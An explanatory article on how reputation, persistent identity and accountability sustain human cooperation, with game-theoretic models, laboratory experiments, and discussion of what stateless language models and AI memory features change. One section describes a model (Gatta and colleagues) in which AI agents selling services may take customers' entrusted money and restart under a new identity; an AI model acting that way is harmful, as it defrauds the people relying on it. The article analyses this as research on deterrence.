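# Reputation, persistent identity and long-run accountability in human norm keeping, and what their absence means for language models

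## How remembered conduct keeps norms, and where a language model differs

Reputation is what others believe about a party based on its past conduct and use to decide how to treat it. People keep many of their shared rules partly because others will treat them worse if they sell bad goods or break a promise. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now give advice, write software and do office work among people who live by such rules. On its own, however, a model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next.

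Suppose a village roofer charges a widow for new slates but lays old ones. When the roof leaks in November, her nephew climbs up, sees the weathered edges and tells the story in the pub. By spring, two households have hired a man from the next town, a third will pay the roofer only after an inspection, and the builders' merchant has stopped giving him credit. He has now lost more than he saved on the slates. He redoes the widow's roof at his own expense and, for some years at least, uses new slates when he has charged for them.

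The rule that a tradesman supplies what he charges for is a norm, a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow and may punish one another for breaking. The lost jobs and the refused credit are sanctions, penalties that others impose for breaking a norm. The villagers' belief that the roofer passes off old slates is his reputation. It can hurt him only while people connect the story to him, which requires a persistent identity, a name or marker that stays with the same party over time. The roofer has one because everybody knows his face and his van. If he moved three valleys away and traded under another name, the talk could go on in the old village without harming him.

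Accountability is more formal. A party is accountable when it must answer for its conduct to someone who can impose consequences. The widow holds the roofer accountable if she withholds the last instalment until he explains the slates, or takes him to court. When people talk about him in the pub, he has no chance to give his side, and nobody has to check whether the story is true.

Reputation informs people, so that a newcomer with a leaking chimney learns which roofer to avoid, and it disciplines the roofer, who buys new slates because he knows people talk. It can also inform without disciplining. If the roofer cheats from a fixed habit that no loss of business will break, the talk still protects the newcomer. Discipline requires a party that expects to be around later, cares about what it would lose and can change what it does. It also requires others to treat those with good and bad reputations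 differently. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, a review of the mathematical work on reputation, remarks that striving for a good image would make little sense if everyone got the same treatment anyway.

Reputation can inform others only if past conduct predicts future conduct. Sigmund points out that reciprocity rests on an unstated assumption that players act consistently. This assumption is reasonable for a village roofer but less obviously so for a language model.

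### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

Two small games model the roofer's temptation precisely. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The roofer cooperates by laying new slates, and the customer by paying in full. Each cell below gives the first player's score and then the second's.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
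|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and defecting always earns one point more: 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both defect for this reason, each gets 1 point when they could have had 2. If they play once and never hear of each other again, the game gives them no reason to cooperate. If they will meet again, each can practice direct reciprocity, which means treating the other as the other treated them last time.

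The donation game isolates one half of that exchange. A donor can give up c points to give a recipient b points, where b is larger than c. Suppose b is 2, c is 1, and two players each have the chance to give to the other. If both give, each gains 2 and loses 1, for a net score of 1. If neither gives, each scores 0. If only one gives, the giver scores −1 and the other player scores 2. Adding 1 to every score reproduces the numbers in the table.

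Separating the halves is useful because the donor and recipient never need to meet again. In the simplest model that Sigmund describes, players from a large population meet in random pairs, so the same two almost never meet twice. Each player has an image, good or bad, based only on what that player did when last a donor. Some players always help, some never do, and some help only recipients with a good image. When the population includes players of this third kind, a donor who refuses to help saves 1 now but may lose 2 later, because a third party unaffected by the refusal may withhold help.

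Indirect reciprocity means treating people according to how they treated others. Most of what happened to the roofer was indirect reciprocity, since the households that stopped hiring him had not been harmed by his slates. Whether the threat is strong enough depends on how likely further dealings are and how well the record of past conduct reaches others. Formal models work out these conditions in detail.

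### What a language model carries over

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives probabilities for what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, typically billions of numbers set during training. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it written by people. A program measures the error in each prediction and adjusts the weights to reduce it, repeating this a vast number of times. Further training favours answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. The developer (the organisation that trains the model) then fixes the weights and releases them as a model version.

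Software produces a reply by feeding the conversation so far into the model, picking a token using the probabilities the model outputs, adding it to the text and running the model again. This doesn't alter the weights, so the model is the same after the conversation as it was before.

A language model stores no record of prompts and outputs between interactions, so it will not recall a commitment from last week unless somebody puts the earlier exchange back into its input. Perrier and Bennett (2025) call this property statelessness in *Position*, a paper on why agents built from language models are unlike ordinary agents.

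Conversations can still change a model's weights, but slowly. OpenAI explains in its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* that it may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user has switched off the relevant setting. But this can only happen in a later round of training, and the developer chooses what that training includes.

During a conversation, the model works from its context window, the text it can process at one time. Anthropic's Claude Code is a coding agent, a model with tools that let it act on files and programs. According to Anthropic, its window holds the user's instructions, the files the agent has read, its own responses, and some material that never appears on the user's screen. Each new session begins with a fresh window. In many chat programs, a user can also edit an earlier message and rerun the reply, which removes the first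 attempt from the window.

External memory works around the fresh start by storing text outside the model's weights and putting it into a later context window. Anthropic describes two kinds in Claude Code, instruction files that people write and notes that the agent writes itself from users' corrections and preferences. Both load at the start of every conversation, but only as text for the model to read. Anthropic cautions that they are not enforced settings, that Claude follows long instruction files less often, and that it may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions.

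Perrier and Bennett consider a model with such notes still stateless. Its apparent persistence depends on how someone selects, shortens or appends the old text, and a missing or altered passage can lose or reverse an earlier decision. They add that the same prompt can produce different answers, because the software samples from probabilities, and that small changes in wording can change an answer greatly. This weakens the assumption of consistency, since a record predicts little about a party whose conduct depends on how a request is phrased. How much this matters in practice has to be measured, and may well vary by model and task. People also forget and behave differently in different company, but the roofer's customers cannot edit his memory.

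### Whose memory, and about whom

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer external memory in late 2026. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's version developed. In April 2024 it was a list of saved notes, which the system wrote mostly when given a strong cue, such as a request to remember something. A year later, a background process began drawing on past chats as well. The 2026 version relies mainly on that process and revises entries as time passes, so a trip planned for July is later recorded as one the user took.

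Anthropic turns Claude's memory on by default for individual plans, free and paid, according to its *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Google made Gemini recall past chats for paying subscribers in 2025, and 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that free users everywhere except Europe were starting to get the feature. Google's announcement for Canada described it as on by default. Coding agents, including Claude Code, have since added memory too. OpenAI's Codex can carry context from earlier work into later work once the user enables it, according to OpenAI's *Memories*.

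Nearly all of this memory is about the user. The summary page that Google began rolling out in November 2026 sorts what Gemini remembers under headings such as background, relationships, work and interests, and lets the user edit or delete any of it (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*). A typical entry records that someone is vegetarian or has moved a deadline. The closest thing to a record of the assistant's own conduct is the notes Claude Code makes from corrections, which are meant to stop it repeating a mistake on that user's project.

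The memory store is also private. On company plans, Anthropic does not let even the account's owner view or edit an employee's individual memories, although data exports include them. There are good reasons for this privacy, but if a chatbot misleads the widow about her roof, any record in its memory stays in her account, and the next customer's conversation starts without it. She can tell people, but she cannot put her experience where the next customer or their chatbot will come across it.

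Reputation helps keep a village trader honest because villagers share their memories of how the trader treated each customer. Ratings on the trading site eBay work in the same way, by pooling the verdicts of many buyers and sellers. Sigmund credits this very simple system with supporting a remarkably high level of honesty there.

Some workplace AI products have shared memory, but their makers didn't build it to track reputation. Claude Tag, a product in public beta that puts Claude into the workplace chat program Slack, keeps notes by channel, and anyone in the channel can read and correct them. Anthropic advises customers to use the notes for stable facts, "not a running log of events", whereas a reputation combines a record of past events with a judgment about them.

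Tencent launched a beta of a similar system, Team Memory, in August 2026. Agents across a team read from a common store, though each new entry stays private until someone shares it. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, found nothing in the product's documentation on how to correct or retire a wrong fact that other agents had already used, or on what happens when two agents' memories disagree, and human gossip also has no set procedure for either problem.

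### Who "the AI" is

People need to direct blame at someone or something specific, and "the AI" is vague. Suppose a software firm adds Claude Tag to its sales staff's private channel. Someone asks for last quarter's revenue, Claude posts a wrong figure, and a manager sends it to a client.

Anthropic is the developer. The firm is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to use, and its administrator chose which tools and data Claude could access. The model version is the set of weights that ran that day, which may have been in use for thousands of other customers at the same time. The instance is the running copy that handled this request, with its own context window, and its work ended when the task did. "Claude" is the persona, the named character with a recognisable manner that training and instructions produce and that users meet across versions.

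In the channel, the persona will get the bad reputation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a single Claude in each channel that deals with everyone there, so colleagues will all have seen the mistake and can attribute it to the same name. But the instance that made the mistake is gone, and Anthropic may put a newer version behind that name. A salesman who still distrusts Claude a year later may be distrusting a model that the channel no longer uses. Nothing will change unless the developer retrains the model or the deployer alters its instructions or access.

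The agent's identity does give the firm something fixed to track and revoke. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) describes a design in which Claude acts in shared channels through its own accounts rather than an employee's. Each private channel has a separate identity, while the public channels share one. The system records every network call made with the agent's credentials and every write to memory, and an administrator can revoke an identity to end Claude's access everywhere that identity is used.

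This is fully a persistent identity, except that what persists is an account. The firm can trace the wrong figure to the account and close it, but it is disputed whether closing it would sanction an AI agent, or whether such an agent can have a reputation. The account also does not cover everything Claude does for the firm. In a direct message, Claude works through the user's account and puts that user's name on the result, so the same wrong figure would go on an employee's record.

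## Formal models of when reputation sustains cooperation

The prospect of losing customers keeps a roofer from using old slates only if those customers are worth more to him than the money he would save. Game theorists write this comparison as inequalities. Each sets a minimum, such as how likely further dealings must be or how widely others must know a player's record. Below that minimum, a self-interested player does better by cheating.

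### Repeated play between the same two players

Suppose the same two players repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma above, and after each round another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. Each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever, which is the harshest punishment the game allows.

A player who always cooperates expects 2 points now, 2δ from the next round, 2δ² from the one after, and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 3 points once and 1 point in every later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

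2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

Defecting gains 1 point today and loses 1 point in each later round. If δ is the probability that another round follows, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.5 the player expects one later round and breaks even by defecting. At δ = 0.8 the player expects four, so defecting loses 4 points on average to gain 1. δ is high for a roofer in a village full of ageing roofs and close to zero for one who is passing through.

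Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect, both will defect at any value of δ.

### A known last round

The calculation assumes there is always some chance of another round. If both players instead know they will play exactly ten rounds, both defect in the tenth, since defecting then has no later consequences. They know in round nine that both will defect in round ten whatever happens, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it applies equally to a game of ten thousand rounds. It is the most extreme form of end-game defection, in which cooperation breaks down because few or no further interactions remain.

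In experiments, people often cooperate for a good part of finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that self-interested players might do so if one of them had a small doubt about whether the other was calculating. Suppose a player thinks there is a probability p that her partner automatically plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying her last move. A calculating partner then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because an unprovoked defection would reveal that he is calculating. Once she knows this, backward induction applies and neither can expect more than 1 point a round. While her doubt lasts, both players have reason to keep cooperating.

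Kreps and colleagues treat p as a measure of the partner's reputation. With the payoffs used here, they prove that the calculating partner will keep up the act while more than 2 + 8/p rounds remain. If p is 10%, that threshold is 82 rounds, whether the game lasts 200 rounds or 2,000. They note that the bound is loose, so cooperation may break down much later. Cooperation can last even if she knows that he is calculating, as long as he is not sure that she knows.

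Doubt about the length of the game has a similar effect. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller later tested the model of Kreps and colleagues on human players.

### Image scoring

Indirect reciprocity needs a different model, which Nowak and Sigmund (1998) built on the donation game in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. Each player has an image score that rises by one when they help as a donor and falls by one when they refuse. Each player helps anyone whose score reaches a threshold, which varies from player to player. Players with higher payoffs leave more offspring with the same threshold, so successful strategies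 spread by selection without anybody having to plan ahead.

To get an exact condition, Nowak and Sigmund reduced the score to the simple good or bad image described earlier. They pitted defectors, who never help, against discriminators, who refuse recipients they know to be bad and give everyone else the benefit of the doubt. If q is the probability that a discriminator knows a recipient's record, discriminators can hold out against defectors only when

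q > c/b.

A player who helps gives up c points now. The good record this earns adds b points later only if the next donor knows about it, since a donor who doesn't know would have helped anyway. If the next donor knows the record with probability q, the record is worth about q × b, and a player gains by helping only when q × b is greater than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, q must be above one third, so village gossip would have to reach more than one household in three. At q = 0.25, a player who refuses to help saves 1 point and loses only 0.75 in expected help.

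For the record to matter, players must also play more than (bq + c)/(bq − c) rounds on average. With the same costs and benefits, this threshold is 2 rounds if everybody knows every record, 5 if q is 0.5 and 11 if q is 0.4. Discriminators have to be fairly common at the start, because a handful of them among defectors will do worse than the defectors.

Nowak and Sigmund also simulated groups in which about ten onlookers saw each act, so the share of the group that witnessed it fell from about half in groups of 20 to about a tenth in groups of 100. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

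The threshold for q depends on how the model represents reputation. In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, where reputations and help come in degrees, incomplete knowledge mainly affects how the population settles and does not change the overall conclusion about stability.

### Punishing without losing one's own good name

Nowak and Sigmund point out that under image scoring, a discriminator lowers his own score by refusing to help even a bad player. The builders' merchant who cuts off the roofer's credit gets a record of refusing credit.

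This weakens the incentive to punish. If a good score is valuable enough to justify helping good recipients, it also justifies helping bad ones, because the score rises by the same amount. Players who help everybody can therefore spread among the discriminators. Once enough players help everybody, defectors do well again, and the simulations cycle endlessly between cooperation and defection. Errors make this instability worse. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites later modelling in which image scoring could not keep cooperation stable once players sometimes failed to give help they intended to give.

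Standing rules deal with this by taking the recipient's reputation into account when judging the donor. The table compares image scoring with two such rules.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

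Under either standing rule the merchant keeps his good name. Under stern judging he would lose it by continuing to give the roofer credit.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for rules that sustain cooperation despite errors and found eight, now known as the leading eight, which include simple standing and stern judging. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, describe what the eight have in common. Good players stay good by helping one another, and anyone who refuses to help a good player becomes bad. A good player can refuse to help a bad one and stay good, and a bad player can become good again by helping a good one. If errors are extremely rare, all eight are stable whenever b is larger than c.

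Glynatsi and colleagues then worked out what happens when errors are common. Let μ be the chance that the community records the wrong verdict, e the chance that a donor who means to help fails to, and ε the chance that a refusal passes for help. Simple standing and stern judging are stable when

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − ε)].

If all three error rates are 10%, b has to be at least 1.54 times c, so b = 3 and c = 1 easily meet the condition. If the only error is that the community mistakes some refusals for help, the condition becomes 1 − ε > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the community must recognise more than one third of refusals as refusals. The minimum for q under image scoring was the same.

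All this assumes that everyone agrees on who is good, which Glynatsi and colleagues call a strong idealisation. Suppose only half the village has heard about the slates. Those people think the merchant was right to refuse the roofer credit. The others think less of him for turning away an honest man. When they stop buying from him, the first half thinks less of them. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes how such disagreements start when people see different events or misread the same one, and how they then multiply. Simulations suggest that when information is private and incomplete, the leading eight no longer work as they do with public reputations. A single public rating avoids these disagreements, but everyone who relies on it will share its mistakes.

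### Starting again under a new name

A defector may also be able to leave the record behind. An identity reset means returning under a new identity to escape a damaged record, and a cheap pseudonym is an identity that costs little to create and little to abandon. The following extension of the first calculation is an illustration and comes from none of the papers discussed here. Suppose a defector escapes his record with probability r, and others then trust him as they would any newcomer. He still gains 1 point today, but he loses a point in each later round only with probability 1 − r. Cooperation now requires

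(1 − r) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/(2 − r).

When r is 0, the threshold is the original 1/2. At δ = 0.8, cooperation fails once r exceeds 0.75. When escape is certain, δ would have to be 1, so cooperation fails in any game that might end.

An entry fee can restore cooperation. If defectors can always escape their record by returning as newcomers, a defector gains 1 point now and pays the fee only if there is a next round, which has probability δ. The fee must therefore be at least 1/δ, or 1.25 points at δ = 0.8. Honest newcomers must pay it too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

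Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that a community may impose something like this fee without charging money. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma, with each of the payoffs above reduced by one point. After every round, a share α of the members leaves and newcomers replace them, so 1 − α takes the place of δ. With permanent names and no mistakes, full cooperation is possible when α is at most 1/2, which matches the condition δ ≥ 1/2. With free name changes, players could still threaten that everyone will defect forever after a single defection. But in a large population someone will soon defect by mistake, and then all cooperation ends.

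One arrangement that survives mistakes requires newcomers to "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets a veteran in good standing, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran is sometimes allowed to defect. Anyone who abandons a name has to start again as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick saw milder versions on the internet of their day, such as eBay sellers who might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods. If α is 0.2 (δ = 0.8), their formula has veterans defect in about 69% of such meetings. A newcomer then expects to score 1.25 points less than a veteran in that round, which equals the entry fee calculated above.

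They also proved that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than this one. Players average 1 − α/(2 − α) points a round, or 0.89 when α is 0.2, compared with 1 under full cooperation. This population therefore loses about 11% of the gains from cooperation because name changes are free, even though every veteran who avoids mistakes follows the rules.

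Charging an actual fee avoids the lost cooperation, but when some players are much richer than others, a fee large enough to deter the rich may keep out the poor. A bond that misbehaving players forfeit would spare honest ones the charge, but some central authority would have to decide who had misbehaved. Friedman and Resnick preferred names that a person can obtain only once per community. A trusted intermediary would issue them, using encryption so that it could not tell which name belonged to whom. People could still use ordinary names, but others would have good reason to distrust anyone who did. This brings r close to zero without revealing anyone's real identity.

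### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains 1 point however good the player's record is, but in business, a trusted firm usually handles more of other people's money and so could steal more. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this in *Tempting the Agent*. Their main application is AI agents that sell services under identities not tied to an accountable person or company.

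The model describes an agent's reputation with two state variables, each between 0 and 1. F is the agent's average score, and M is the depth of the record behind that score. Business grows with both, so a perfect rating from three thousand customers attracts more business than the same rating from three. In each period the agent can work honestly, collecting a fee and choosing how much to spend on quality, or it can take a share of what customers have entrusted to it and start again from a penalised position.

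A better reputation always makes the agent's position more valuable, but it can also make cheating more tempting. Gatta and colleagues found that when reputations change slowly and there is no deposit, temptation rises with reputation if θ > f/(1 − β). Here θ is the share of the business that the agent could take, f is the honest fee, and β is the weight that the agent gives to the next period, much like δ. Their simulations use θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06. If β is 0.9, all present and future fees on each unit of business are worth 0.60 to the agent now, less than the 0.70 it could take at once, so a growing reputation makes cheating more attractive. If β is 0.95, the fees are worth 1.20, and a growing reputation makes cheating less attractive. Cheating can still be unprofitable when temptation is rising, because its profitability also depends on what happens to the agent afterwards.

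A forfeitable deposit proportional to the business an agent handles reduces what the agent can gain by cheating. It also ties up money that could have earned a return elsewhere, a cost that honest agents bear too. Gatta and colleagues prove that a larger deposit never increases the effort an honest agent puts into quality and may reduce it. If tying up money is expensive enough, a larger deposit can even increase the temptation to cheat for an agent with a lot of business. In the limiting case that they solve exactly, though, a larger deposit never makes an honest agent start cheating. They advise market operators to set the deposit no higher than deterrence requires.

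They also find that forcing a cheat to restart under a new identity generally deters cheating better than letting it continue under its damaged one. In their simulations, a new identity starts with a score and a depth of 0.01 each and attracts almost no business, while an agent that keeps its old name also keeps the depth of its record. In the illustration above, by contrast, a cheat with a new name regains everyone's trust at once. The problem of easily replaced pseudonyms therefore arises only where strangers are willing to trust a new name.

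### What changes for a language model

These models assume players who can remember or look up a record, so applying them to a stateless language model requires some inference. Statelessness most directly lowers q. When a model decides whether to help or trust someone, q is zero unless external memory or a shared rating supplies that party's record. With b = 3 and c = 1, a record that reaches the model in one conversation out of four is not enough to sustain cooperation. One in two is enough if the players interact for more than five rounds on average.

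The people who deal with the model still have their own memories, so statelessness need not lower q on their side. It also doesn't change r, which depends on how easily someone can replace the agent's account or name. Its effect on δ depends on who counts as the player. An instance that ends with its task has no next round, but the developer and the deployer will probably deal with the same customers next month, and their δ may be as high as any other firm's.

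A high δ only helps if the player wants the later points and can foresee losing them. Gatta and colleagues assume an agent that weighs all its future profits, which reasonably describes a company running AI agents for money. It fits the language model itself less well, because the model does not keep the fees, and being trained to predict text and please graders is not the same as caring whether a customer comes back in three years.

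Image scoring requires no foresight, because selection removes the strategies that earn less. Selection could work similarly on language models if developers retrained or withdrew versions that treated people badly, or if customers moved to other models. But the developers or customers would first have to notice the bad treatment.

Training a model to maximise its own rewards may not give it the foresight either. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, trained artificial agents, not language models, in a donation game where recipients rated donors and later donors could see the ratings. Standard reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour by trial and error, produced agents that treated everybody alike in every setting where success required telling good recipients from bad. A good act benefited the agent only through many other players' judgments, and the learning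 method could not trace the benefit back to the act. An agent given a method that explicitly calculates this chain of effects earned 99% of the score for full cooperation.

A language model might also cooperate without considering reward, because it learned from text by people who did. The thresholds for δ, q and r would then be a poor guide to its behavior.

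## Laboratory experiments on reputation and known endings

In laboratory versions of the donation game, students play for real money behind partitions and under invented names, so they know each other only by the past choices shown on a screen. In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) ran the game with 79 Swiss students in eight groups. A donor could pay 2 francs to give a recipient 4, and each student played each role six times. The experimenters told the students that nobody they helped could help them back. Before choosing, the donor saw all of the recipient's earlier decisions to give or refuse. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had better records of giving than those who got nothing.

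Russell, Stoilova and Dosoftei (2020), in *Cooperation through image scoring*, repeated the experiment with 60 people in London, using gifts that cost the giver 50p and were worth £2 to the recipient. They scored each player's record from −5 to +5. Players who were given a gift scored on average 0.92 points above their group's mean for that round, and those who were refused scored 0.46 below it. A second statistical method gave the same result only when the researchers left out the eleven players, about a fifth of the total, who always gave or never did. The result therefore describes people who give to some recipients and refuse others.

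In London, players who gave more often also went home with less money, partly because the computer assigned roles at random and gave some people nine turns as donor and others only two. Russell and colleagues suspect that twelve rounds were too few for a good reputation to make up for the money given away to earn it.

Semmann (2003), *Human Cooperative Behavior*, describes an experiment that fixed part of some players' records in advance, whereas players in the previous two experiments made their own. Each of twelve groups of seven students included a plant, a student secretly following instructions. The plants alternated between helping and refusing the other players. When asked to donate to UNICEF, the plants in six groups always agreed and those in the other six always refused. The real players refused to help the charitable plants 30% of the time and the uncharitable ones 52% of the time,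 a difference worth DM 12.80 over 16 rounds. With only six plants of each kind, the difference was narrowly significant on a one-sided test. A good record improved how others treated a player, but each mark given to UNICEF brought back only about a third of a mark.

### Reputation and the common pool

In a public goods game, each player can pay into a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among everyone. In *Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'*, Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) had groups of six play this game. Each player could contribute DM 2.50, and the experimenters doubled the pool. A player got back only 83 pfennigs of their own DM 2.50, but if all six contributed, each would double their money. Contributions in such games usually start high and then decline.

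The experiment involved 114 first-year students in Hamburg, divided into 19 groups. Ten groups alternated between a round of the pool and a round of the donation game, in which a donor could see how the recipient had behaved in both. The other nine played eight pool rounds first and then eight donation rounds. Contributions to the pool fell in these nine groups, but in the alternating groups they were about as high in the eighth pool round as in the first.

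The gap in average contributions is about 2.2 standard deviations of the group averages, calculated from the published test statistics. That is a large effect, partly because averages for groups of six vary less than individual contributions do. Players who had just refused to pay into the pool were more likely to be refused help in the next donation round. Refusing to help saved the donor DM 2.50, whereas fining a cheat usually costs the person who imposes the fine.

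All the groups then played four more pool rounds. The experimenters told roughly half of them that no more donation rounds would follow. Contributions fell in those groups but not in the others. The groups differed only in whether the players knew that nobody would act on their record again. Semmann also describes a later experiment in which students used two pseudonyms and contributed much more under the one they also used in the donation game.

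### Gossip, and the reasons for a refusal

To test how well hearsay replaces observation, Milinski's group ran an experiment with 126 students in Kiel, Münster and Vienna, in groups of nine. When donors saw six of a recipient's past choices, the share who helped rose by about nine percentage points for each time the recipient had given, from roughly 27% for someone who had never given to 79% for someone who always had. Other donors saw only a comment of at most 50 characters that another student had written about the same choices. For them, the share who helped rose only from about 48% to 60% across the same range, and that slope was not statistically significant. Generous players therefore received less help than their records would have earned them, and mean players received more.

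The students' comments were generally honest, and readers mostly understood them as intended, but a single comment blurred the difference between good and bad records. Milinski (2016) argues in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* that several comments about the same person convey a reputation fairly reliably.

Gossip also swayed donors who could see the recipient's record. The experimenters showed donors all six of the recipient's choices and added invented comments, which they said described those same choices. With no comment, 62% of donors helped. A comment calling the recipient generous or "a really cool guy" raised this to 75%, and one calling the recipient a miser or uncooperative lowered it to 50%. The people who wrote real comments had nothing to gain by lying, whereas a roofer commenting on a rival usually does. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when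 it is pro-socially motivated* states its main finding in its title.

People may also judge an act without considering the reason for it. The merchant who cuts off a cheat's credit keeps his reputation under standing rules but loses some of it under image scoring. *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (Milinski, Semmann and colleagues, 2001) compared the two rules in 23 groups of six students, each with a planted seventh player who refused to help anyone. If the students followed a standing rule, refusing this player should not have harmed a donor's reputation.

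When donors had refused the plant, other players later turned them down almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. These donors also gave more readily to everyone else, which makes sense if they expected to lose credit for the refusal. In 12 of the groups, the screen also showed information that could have justified a refusal, but this had no obvious effect. Milinski notes that this may be because all the players had already watched every earlier round.

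Sigmund suggests that weighing reasons may take too much mental effort. Milinski adds that one missing fact can make it impossible to judge someone's standing. To know whether a refusal was justified, an observer has to know whether the person who was refused deserved help, which may depend on whether that person's own last refusal was justified, and so on. A running total of helpful acts is still usable when a few facts are missing.

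The evidence is mixed. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels had people play fourteen rounds in which nobody met the same partner twice. Milinski cites their results as similar to his own, but *Measuring Indirect Reciprocity* (Stanca, 2007) reports that their donors gave more when they knew what the recipient had last done, and more still when they also knew how the recipient's own partner had last behaved. People probably do consider the reasons for a refusal when they see them on the screen in a simple form. If the village hears only that the merchant refused credit, he should expect to lose some goodwill.

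### Repaying, passing on and rewarding

Some experiments on "indirect reciprocity" do not measure reputation. Dufwenberg, Gneezy and colleagues (2001) used a trust game in *Direct versus Indirect Reciprocity*. A sender passes money to a responder, the experimenter multiplies it, and the responder may send some back. In the direct version, responders could repay the person who had trusted them. In the indirect version, with two pairs, each responder could give only to the other pair's sender, without knowing what that sender had done.

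Stanca reports that senders gave more on average in the direct version but got back more than they had sent only in the indirect version. The difference in returns between the versions was not statistically significant. He also argues that the rate of return is a poor measure of reciprocity, since a responder who is generous to everyone would raise it too. A more basic limit for the study of reputation is that responders in the indirect version knew nothing about the person they were paying, so they could pass on a kindness but could not reward a good record.

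Stanca separated the two in games played only once, where no one could expect a later reward. The first player could send up to 20 tokens, which the experimenter tripled, and the second player then chose what to give. Second players gave more after larger gifts, whether they were repaying their own benefactor, passing the kindness on to someone else, or rewarding a person for a gift to a third party. Only the last involves reputation. The effect was strongest when second players passed the kindness on. Herne, Lappalainen and Kestilä-Kekkonen (2013), in *Experimental comparison of direct, general, and indirect reciprocity*, found repaying and passing on equally strong, so the ranking remains uncertain.

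People's own experience with someone can also displace what they know about how that person treated others. *How Altruistic Is Indirect Reciprocity* describes laboratory jobs in which workers who could see only a coworker's wage tried harder when it was higher. When they could see their own wage, the coworker's wage made no difference. On this evidence, a household that has had ten years of good work from the roofer may disregard the story about the widow.

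### When players know which round is last

Backward induction predicts that self-interested players who know when the last round is will defect from the start. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 people play 25 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, with a new anonymous opponent for each game. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end and then defected.

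With practice, players could still learn to defect earlier and earlier, starting from the last round. The table uses the earlier payoffs (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), with C for cooperate and D for defect. Each row shows a habit both players might have settled into. The last column shows what one player could score by defecting one round earlier than the other expects, if the other then defects for the rest of the game.

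| Rounds 1–6 | Round 7 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Score for each | Score from defecting one round earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | C | C | C | 20 | 21 |
| C | C | C | C | D | 19 | 20 |
| C | C | C | D | D | 18 | 19 |
| C | C | D | D | D | 17 | 18 |
| C | D | D | D | D | 16 | 17 |

At each step, one player can gain a point by moving first. Once the other player expects this, both are a point worse off than before, and each has a reason to move even earlier.

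But defecting too early lowers a player's score. Against someone who will cooperate through round nine, a player earns 20 points by first defecting in round nine, 19 by waiting until round ten, and only 18 by starting in round seven. A player who is unsure about new opponents may therefore be slow to start defecting in earlier rounds, even if she fully understands the logic.

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether this happens. Selten and Stoecker found that defection began earlier as players gained experience, while Andreoni and Miller found that it began later. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed data from five of the seven earlier studies that met their criteria and ran a new experiment. They found that players learn to cooperate up to some round and then stop, and that among pairs who establish cooperation, the first defection comes earlier with experience. An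 average over all pairs can hide this. If fewer people defect in round one as they learn the game, the average first defection may come later even while established cooperation breaks down sooner.

A single laboratory session is too short to show where the process ends. In an online experiment published in 2017, Mao and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection came earlier in the game for several days, then settled after about a week. Roughly 40% of the players kept cooperating for as long as their partner did, even though it cost them money. Using a learning model, Mao and colleagues estimated that a large enough minority of such players could keep cooperation from unravelling completely, because the others would still profit from cooperating with them for most of each game.

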